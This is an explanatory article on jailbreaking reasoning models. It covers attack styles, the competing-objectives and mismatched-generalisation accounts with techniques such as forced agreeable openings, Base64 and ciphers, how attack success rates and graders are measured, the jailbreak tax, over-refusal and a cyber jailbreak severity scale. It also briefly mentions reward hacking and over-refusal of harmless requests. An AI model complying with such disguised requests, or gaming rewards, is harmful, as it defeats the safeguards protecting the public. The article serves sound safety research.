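# Jailbreaking reasoning models: attack styles, how success is measured, and whether thinking makes models safer

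## Reasoning models, refusals and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets an AI model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and developers have trained their models against them ever since without eliminating them. Since 2024 the targets have included reasoning models, which are language models that write a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer. These models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, but this skill does not reliably make them safer. Some are very hard to jailbreak, while others give way more often than comparable models that do not reason. Researchers have been trying to work out why, and what makes some reasoning models more robust than others.

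### How a model learns to reason and to refuse

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes a thinking trace, also called a chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, check it and start again. The answer then depends on the trace as well as the prompt. Only some services show users the trace.

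The length of the trace varies a good deal between problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used fewer than 100 tokens on a sum like 1+1 and an average of 8,793 on problems from mathematics contests (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). A model's thinking budget is the amount of reasoning text it may or must produce.

Models acquire this habit largely through reinforcement learning, in which training makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, shows the method in a pure form. For each question the system sampled 16 attempts. A fixed rule then checked each one, comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running a program against a set of tests, and a second rule checked that the trace and the answer sat between the right markers. The system scored each attempt against the other attempts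 at the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, that a correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and that all 16 have the right format. The correct attempts then score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training shifts the model towards the correct ones. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew longer although nobody had asked for length. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this approach by its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

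That reward depends on whether the final answer is right and does not measure harm. Guo and colleagues deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained.

Refusal has to be trained differently, because no compiler can check whether a model was right to turn down a request, so developers rely on judgement. For the full DeepSeek-R1 model, the team gathered 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and used them to train a separate reward model, which then scored R1's output, including its reasoning trace. The team used rewards from learned judges like this one only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because it had found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. This makes a learned judge of safety harder to use for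 long training runs than an exact rule, which can drive training for thousands of steps. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's behaviour, attributes R1's weaknesses to a lack of extensive safety training.

### Refusals and the checks around them

Companies that run models as a service usually back up the model's own refusals with safety classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers and can block them. DeepSeek's service flags conversations that contain certain keywords and sends them to DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning chat model, which reviews them against written standards.

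Guo and colleagues tested both DeepSeek models with and without this outside check. They randomly combined questions from a set of 1,120, on topics such as crime, discrimination and physical harm, with 2,232 jailbreak templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the replies as safe, unsafe or rejected, and the figures below are the share it graded unsafe.

| | Direct questions | Questions with a jailbreak |
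|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the outside check | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the outside check | 8.5% | 4.3% |

Without the check, the two models differ by almost 50 percentage points under attack, but someone who tested only the hosted service would conclude that they are about equally safe. The check even made jailbreaks less effective than direct questions, probably because the templates made the attempts easy to detect. The R1 service rejected 87.3% of the jailbreaks. The 85.9% figure applies to R1 when it is downloaded and run without added safeguards, and it is a poor guide to what users of DeepSeek's own service would see.

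The same problem affects comparisons between companies' models. In this test, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the jailbreak prompts, but that figure includes the effect of any checks OpenAI ran outside the model, so we can't tell how much of the difference between o1 and R1 comes from the models themselves.

The table also separates two abilities that are easy to confuse: refusing a plainly worded request and refusing the same request in disguise. On its own, R1 was only somewhat worse than V3 at refusing plain requests but far worse at refusing disguised ones. In *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that newer models resist plain harmful requests better than earlier generations did but are still not robust to jailbreaks.

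### What an attacker can see and change

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person using the model. Prompt injection instead involves hostile text that reaches the model through a document or a tool. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application.

A jailbreaker's options depend on how the developer released the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker can read its entire thinking trace, calculate how a small change to the prompt shifts the probability of each possible next token, and make as many unmonitored attempts as their hardware allows. The attacker can also alter the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), lists further training that removes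 refusals as an attack in its own right, and DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 is vulnerable to it. This is tampering rather than jailbreaking, because it doesn't rely on a prompt, but it means that an open-weight model's refusals restrain only users who don't modify the weights.

A hosted model runs on the company's servers, and the attacker sends and receives text. The company can hide the trace, limit queries, keep logs and close accounts. Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and black-box if the attacker has little or none. Some attacks fall in between, because some hosted services reveal token probabilities or let customers fine-tune the model. NIST points out that attack strings found by search on an open model can also work on closed ones, so keeping the weights private doesn't fully protect a model from white-box methods.

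### Three styles of attack

A common way to sort jailbreaks on reasoning models comes from *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China*, a February 2025 blog post by the security firm Adversa AI. The firm tried one example of each style, and one mixture, on seven chatbots. Some resisted every attack and others resisted none. Adversa AI sells this kind of testing, and it offered the categories as a practical scheme with no theory behind them. The styles are easiest to see in a harmless case, such as a newspaper's chatbot that its developer has trained never to give away the answers to today's crossword.

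A linguistic attack uses meaning and social framing. For example, the user might ask for a short story in which a retired puzzle-setter reads the solutions aloud to her grandson. Adversa AI compares this style to social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters play on people.

A programming attack hides the request in code, string operations or a cipher. The user might ask for a small database table with one column for clues and another for solutions, so that the model gives the forbidden answers as part of a technical exercise.

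An adversarial attack exploits the way a model processes tokens, using text that may mean nothing to a human reader. The user asks for the answers openly and adds an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent gibberish that a search program has selected because it makes the chatbot more likely to comply. Adversa AI's definition also involves automated search, but for strings that look unlike a forbidden word and have nearly the same internal representation in the model.

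The styles describe what an attack consists of but explain little about why it succeeds. An attacker can also combine them, for example by putting a cipher inside a story.

### Why jailbreaks work

The most widely used explanation of why jailbreaks work is older than reasoning models. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They built attacks from each idea and tested them on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the two companies' safety testing and labelled the replies by hand.

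Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but a jailbreak sets up a situation in which refusing would mean doing badly at one of the other two. One family of attacks tells the model to begin its reply with enthusiastic agreement. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless. A refusal is then very unlikely, because refusals hardly ever follow such openings in the training data.

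With this technique alone, GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests. When Wei and colleagues replaced the enthusiastic opening with a plain greeting, the figure fell to 6%, which suggests that the content of the opening caused the effect, not just the addition of an instruction. The result is only suggestive, because the difference is about five requests out of 32 and Claude v1.3 complied with none in either condition. A second family of attacks, which forbids common refusal phrases, showed the same pattern. GPT-4 complied with 25% of the requests, and with none when the researchers inverted the rules.

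Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can understand an input that is unlike anything in its safety training. A model learns its abilities from an enormous and varied body of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, most of them in ordinary language. Wei and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests and Claude v1.3 with 38%. These models were vulnerable because they were capable enough to read the encoding. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read it, so it complied with only 3% of requests, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify.

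Attacks that combined techniques worked best. One that drew on both ideas succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on each model. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against that style, but this training did not protect it from the other attacks.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve either problem. The conflict between goals comes from what training optimises. GPT-4's training method includes terms that keep the model close to its pretrained state while it learns to refuse, so some trade-off exists at any size. Gaps in safety training could widen with scale, because the training has to cover each new ability. Wei and colleagues called instead for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model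 they protect.

This remains a hypothesis. The researchers could not inspect the training of the models they tested, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. But the field now commonly uses the two ideas to describe jailbreaks. NIST classifies role-play under competing objectives and ciphers under mismatched generalisation, which matches the linguistic and programming styles fairly well. It lists attacks that rely on automated search separately. Many of those searches look for text that makes the model begin with agreement, which suggests competing objectives, but the gibberish they can produce is also very unlike the inputs in normal safety training, so it could also fit mismatched generalisation.

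On this account, reasoning models should be easier to jailbreak, because they can decode and follow disguised requests that earlier models could not. But it is equally plausible that reasoning makes them safer. A model that has to decode a disguised request will probably restate it in plain words in its thinking trace, and its safety training covers requests in plain words. The trace also comes before the answer, so the model can assess the request before an agreeable opening commits it to a reply.

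OpenAI built its o-series of reasoning models partly on the hope that reasoning would make them safer. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) presents reasoning as a new way to improve safety and robustness. Its *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught the models the text of its safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the method is based on the observation that stronger reasoners give safer responses when they have a safety policy to work from. A simpler and bolder intuition is that, even without a policy, a model that can think about a request should judge it better than a model that answers straight away.

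## How a successful jailbreak is measured

Researchers usually measure jailbreaks by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that end in a harmful answer. Two teams can attack the same models in the same way and report very different rates, because the rate also depends on which requests they choose, how many tries they allow and how they grade the answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, got an ASR of 96.0% for one type of attack with one grader and 2.7% with another.

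### What the rate counts

A survey of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gives the usual definition of success. A jailbreak succeeds if a grader, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides that the answer fulfils the original harmful request. The grader does not compare the answer with the jailbreak prompt, because disguising the request may have changed its wording too much for a meaningful comparison.

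Some studies count answers. DeepSeek's test of R1, for example, gave the share of individual replies that GPT-4o graded unsafe. Other studies count requests, and treat a request as broken if any of several tries succeeds:

ASR = requests with at least one harmful answer ÷ all requests tested

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that "attack success rate" is a misleading name when a goal counts as achieved if any of several attacks works, since the figure is then a share of the attacker's goals and not of the attacks. The difference can be large. In experiments by Wei and colleagues on Claude v1.3, the rate was 81% for one combined attack and 100% for all the attacks together.

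### Which requests go into the test

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on this kind of testing and found that they reused one set of requests, AdvBench, more than any other. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a language model wrote AdvBench's 520 requests and that 24 of them are for bomb-making instructions, so this one narrow subject makes up about 5% of the score. Other sets include requests that no model could answer, such as one for classified information about nuclear weapons.

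Some of the requests used to test jailbreaks as "harmful" are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Models in that comparison had complied with between 31% and 52% of the prompts without any jailbreak. Several prompts asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers also judged ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy, and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, might break it in seven and would not break it in two. A high attack success rate (ASR) on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

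The wording of harmful requests affects the measured success rate as much as their subject. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests from an existing safety test, AILuminate, in five literary and scholarly styles while keeping the goal the same. Across 31 frontier models, the ASR was 3.84% for the original requests and between 36.8% and 64.7% for the rewritten ones, depending on the style. Testing only the original requests would have made these models look close to safe.

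The same attack prompts can succeed at very different rates when the model's set-up changes. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Adding an ordinary personality description raised the ASR of one attack on Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, from 2% to 58%. With another attack and a newer Llama model, changing the personality cut the rate from 54% to 2%. These are old, small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones, but most published rates come from a single default set-up.

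### How graders disagree

Keyword matching grades a jailbreak attempt by searching the reply for stock refusals such as "I can't help with that" and counts the attempt as a success if it finds none. Because this method is free and nearly instant, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still used it, with a list of 30 phrases, as the main measure for about 215,000 replies. Model graders assess the whole reply. Some are classifiers trained for the job, and others are general chat models given written instructions. Human reviewers can apply more knowledge and judgement, but they are slow and expensive.

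Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers. To judge whether a jailbreak had succeeded, 39 of them used classifiers, 35 used chat models, 14 used keyword matching and 13 used people, and some used more than one method. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition.

Wan and colleagues then gave eight automated graders the same 1,040 replies, which came from two small Llama models under an attack that rarely worked. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand and found success rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. The automated graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 replies, most of them plain failures. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that the researcher had labelled as successes. Graders can therefore agree on most replies while disagreeing on most of the successful attacks.

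The choice of grader even changed which model looked safer. One classifier put the older model's ASR at 4.4% and the newer one's at 1.9%, partly because it missed many answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the first gap could be due to chance. The reference labels also came from a single person. The ASR depended on the scoring threshold as well. When one grader rated answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

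The gaps can be far wider when more of the attacks work. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four graders on 596 answers, each labelled by three people. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people also labelled harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the grader flagged. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the ASR each grader would have reported.

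| Grader | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, a chat model | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a chat model | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The comparison favours the classifier because its developers had collected these answers to validate it. The chat models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a larger model with better instructions might do much better. Gao also found that superficial changes to an answer could change a grader's verdict without removing the harmful content.

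Other checks of model graders have had conflicting results. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a safety classifier agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five of its errors overstated the attacker's success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that leading model graders did no better than chance on average when the attacks, models or data differed from those the graders usually handle. Both results can be true because a grader's accuracy depends on the answers it grades. A team that relies on a model grader needs to check it against human labels on its own data.

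Chouldechova and colleagues show how a grader's errors feed into the result:

expected ASR = (hit rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

A grader's hit rate is the share of real successes it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of failures it counts as successes. Suppose these are 90% and 5%. If the true success rate is 50%, the grader will report 47.5%, which is close. If the true rate is 2%, it will report 6.7%, and most of the successes it counts will be failures. Grading errors therefore affect results most for the most robust models. They can also distort comparisons, because error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues report that two graders often mistook a harmless style of reply from Claude 2.1 for compliance, but seldom made this mistake with other models.

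### StrongREJECT and HarmBench

In 2024, researchers introduced two tests to standardize how jailbreaks are measured. Souly and colleagues built one of them, StrongREJECT, after trying to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. The replies they got were mostly empty or incoherent. StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden requests in six categories, all with answers a person could check, and uses a model to grade how useful each reply would be to the attacker.

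The grader first decides whether the model refused. It then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal always scores zero. If a reply that does not refuse is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, those ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.5, and the score is their average, 0.625. A reply that does not refuse but gets the lowest rating on both scales also scores zero.

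This last feature excludes the "empty jailbreaks" of the paper's title. In one of its examples, the model agrees with theatrical enthusiasm to do something forbidden but then offers no information. Keyword matching counts that reply as a success. Such cases can be common. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 requests into four languages with little training data and tested three small open-weight models. Keyword matching gave an ASR of 96.0%, while a chat model using StrongREJECT's instructions gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's final replies and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English.

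Souly and colleagues tested their grader, StrongREJECT, and seven others on 1,361 replies that five people had scored from 0 to 1. Keyword matching overstated the human score by 0.484 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.012. Keyword matching also tended to rank attacks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 between its ranking and the human one. Attacks that got the model to avoid refusal phrases often didn't produce useful answers.

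StrongREJECT can still give a high score to an answer that is specific and convincing but wrong. It also doesn't measure how much damage a correct answer could do, which the next section covers.

*HarmBench* (2024) tested 18 attack methods on 33 models under the same conditions so that both attacks and models could be compared. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), its requests include both plain ones and "contextual" ones, which place the harmful aim in a realistic setting. Its classifier marks each attempt as either a success or a failure. In Souly and colleagues' comparison with human ratings, the classifier was almost as accurate as StrongREJECT and overstated scores by 0.013.

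Tests of this kind are now close to saturated when the requests are plainly worded, meaning that most leading models score so well that the results barely separate them. Galisai and colleagues measured the 3.84% on AILuminate, not on StrongREJECT or HarmBench, but the requests in all three are similarly explicit. StrongREJECT left models little room to improve on plain requests from the start, because Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the leading models of 2024 already refused. Its requests were meant to be combined with jailbreaks, which pushed scores close to the unsafe end of the scale. When the researchers picked the best of 37 attacks for each request, GPT-4o scored 0.95 out of 1. The StrongREJECT grader has held up better than the requests, and Galisai and colleagues still describe it as the state of the art.

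### How many tries the attacker gets

An attacker who fails can try again, so an ASR means little without the attempt budget, the number of tries allowed against each request. Suppose that every try succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened on the others. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and therefore

P(success within n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model refuses a jailbreak prompt 98% of the time, an attacker who repeats it has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and an 87% chance in a hundred, assuming the tries are independent.

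Real tries are not independent in this way. Requests differ in difficulty, so the same 2% average can come from very different patterns. If two requests in every hundred always succeed and the others never do, the ASR stays at 2% even after a hundred tries. If a tenth of the requests succeed 20% of the time and the rest never do, the ASR rises to about 10% and stops there. Attackers also learn from refusals and change their approach, which can make later tries more likely to succeed. On a hosted service, the company may notice the repeated attempts and close the account. If the software always selects the most probable next token, repeating the same prompt produces the same answer.

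In experiments, repeated tries raise the measured success rate, but not exactly as the formula predicts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one try each, none of their three graders marked any response as a success. With 100 tries each, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT instructions. One of the researchers estimated about 42% from an informal reading. More tries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers, if its errors are independent.

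One attack can look much better than another because it gets more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 comparison in which a new method scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and an older one scored 31%. The new method had produced 392 answers to each request and was scored on the most promising one, while the older method had produced one final answer. In their own test on a smaller Llama 2 model, repeating plain requests 50 times, with settings that made the answers more random, gave an ASR of 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had scored 88% with a similar grader. Much of an attack's apparent strength may come from the number of tries, so a fair test gives the plain request the same number.

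### Why over-refusal belongs beside ASR

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. The over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, shows how much of a low ASR comes from indiscriminate caution. Mia and colleagues tested defences and found that protection could substantially increase over-refusal, slow the model down and reduce the quality of its work. They argue that researchers should judge a defence by how much it improves on the model's existing safety and by its drawbacks.

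Even a low rate of over-refusal can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones, it turns away almost 10,000 legitimate requests, about ten for every harmful request it receives.

Reporting the two rates together also guards against badly chosen prompts. The 160-prompt set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined includes a request for tips on dating apps. A model that wrongly refuses this request gets a better (lower) ASR, but the same behaviour would count against it on a set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

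### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak that gets past a refusal may still make the answer worse. A model that has to decode a cipher or stay in a role while solving a problem may solve it less well, and researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax. Souly and colleagues found early signs of it in two experiments designed to avoid refusals. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden requests and tested them on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and tested them on GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

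If the tax were large and permanent, it would offer some protection, because jailbroken models would be poor helpers. A team at Anthropic tested whether it survives in stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and many came from people who had attacked Anthropic's own safeguards. The team tested five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran Opus 4.6 both normally and with its thinking at the maximum setting. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They measured the tax as

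relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

With a jailbreak, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 7.7%. The table shows their accuracy without a jailbreak, their average accuracy with one and the relative loss. The second column shows how many percentage points the models gained, without a jailbreak, when they could reason before answering, which roughly indicates how much reasoning each set demands.

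| Question set | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | 1 | 82.2% → 55.1% (loss 33.0%) | 89.9% → 87.8% (loss 2.3%) |
| ProtocolQA | 7 | 53.7% → 37.5% (loss 30.2%) | 66.7% → 66.7% (no loss) |
| VCT Text | 7 | 47.9% → 32.7% (loss 31.7%) | 71.9% → 67.4% (loss 6.3%) |
| CloningScenarios | 17 | 57.6% → 39.7% (loss 31.1%) | 97.0% → 73.2% (loss 24.5%) |
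| GPQA Diamond | 25 | 64.6% → 39.1% (loss 39.5%) | 92.4% → 87.3% (loss 5.5%) |

Most of the remaining tax on Opus 4.6 comes from one set, CloningScenarios. The average loss on the other four sets is only 3.5%. Maximum thinking increased the relative loss on CloningScenarios, because it raised accuracy with a jailbreak from 62.7% to 73.2% but raised accuracy without one more, from 75.8% to 97.0%. An attacker would probably care more about the higher accuracy with a jailbreak than about the relative loss.

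Across all the models, the loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. It was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mainly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling the jailbreak competes with working through the problem, but they did not test this. They call the pattern suggestive because they had only five sets of questions, which also differ in length and subject.

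The evidence on ciphers is more direct. The team read transcripts from three of the models and found a strong correlation (0.79) between decoding the question successfully and answering it accurately. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The ability to read ciphers therefore reduces the tax, but it also exposes a model to cipher attacks, as mismatched generalisation predicts. The strongest automated attack in the study reduced the models' accuracy very little. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe to release.

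The test has important limits, since it covers only one company's models and uses harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. Choosing an answer from a list is also easier than writing instructions that work. Raw accuracy understates the damage, because guessing would score 25% on GPQA's four-option questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 39.5% of its accuracy there, but about 64% of its advantage over guessing. The study measured accuracy separately from whether each jailbreak would get past a refusal or an outside check, and most of the 28 do not defeat Anthropic's current safety classifiers.

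Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals worked as a research agent on open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating parts of the work. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, although the agent often reverted to plain language when the jailbreak required a cipher. Zhu and colleagues think that a skilled attacker could adapt the jailbreaks to preserve more of the agent's ability.

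## How serious a jailbreak is, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

An attack success rate counts every success equally. A reply that repeats textbook material counts as much as one that helps a professional hacker break into a bank, provided the grader decides that both fulfil a forbidden request. StrongREJECT's finer score also doesn't account for what the attacker could have found without the model. How serious a jailbreak is became a political issue in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models after learning of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

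### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something the developer blocks only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of them.

Suppose the newspaper with the crossword chatbot blocks hints as well as answers, because a hint sometimes gives the answer away. A minor jailbreak would get a harmless hint out of the chatbot. A narrow one would get the answers to one type of clue, such as anagrams, and a universal one would get any answer in any puzzle.

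The ban on hints is an example of what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A safety classifier can't perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so the developer sets it to block anything that doesn't look very clearly safe. Anthropic uses a margin like this in cybersecurity, where people can use the same skill to repair a program or attack it. It made the margin much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four groups.

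| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
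| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing captured malware | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Whether finding a software flaw is high-risk or low-risk depends on what other companies' models can do, so the line between permitted and forbidden help moves as those models improve, even if Fable 5 stays the same.

A wide margin raises the over-refusal rate and creates more opportunities for minor jailbreaks, because there are more harmless requests to unblock. Simply counting jailbreaks would therefore make a cautious developer look worse than a careless one.

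The danger of a jailbreak also depends on how capable the model is, not only on how broadly the jailbreak works. A universal jailbreak of a weak model may give a criminal nothing useful, while a narrow jailbreak of a very capable model could reveal a single unknown flaw in software that millions of companies use.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which takes breadth and capability into account. The company was working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to powerful models for defensive security work. The levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

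A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output matches or greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | On how many targets and types of attack does the technique work? | One vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
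| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

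The capability gain score depends on the quality of the output. It falls if a jailbroken model produces many supposed flaws and only an expert can tell which are real, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. A large jailbreak tax would also lower it. Ease of weaponization partly overlaps with what an attempt budget measures, since a jailbreak that needs many tries scores lower than one that works immediately.

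Anthropic adds the four scores to get an initial level. Each step on the scale multiplies the quantity being measured, so adding scores, like adding logarithms, is equivalent to multiplying those quantities. This is suitable because a jailbreak that is both broader and easier to use should be worse by the product of the two factors.

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a widely known trick that worked on the first try and on every kind of request would get a high total even if it produced nothing new.

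Anthropic can raise the initial level but not lower it. It might raise the level if one output is dangerous enough on its own, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In two of its examples, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model that month and gets it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it then, so the capability gain is real and the jailbreak is serious. In a third example, someone does the same with a model today. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

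The model does essentially the same thing in all three cases. A severity level is a judgement about a jailbreak at a particular time, and it can fall even if nobody fixes the model. It can also rise if someone posts a technique online that a trusted researcher had kept secret. The technique would go from no points for discoverability to the full score.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has strong cybersecurity safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

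Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, says that, according to the model's documentation, the UK institute developed a jailbreak within hours. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement only if that jailbreak was not universal.

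Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order used export controls, which are legal limits on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners.

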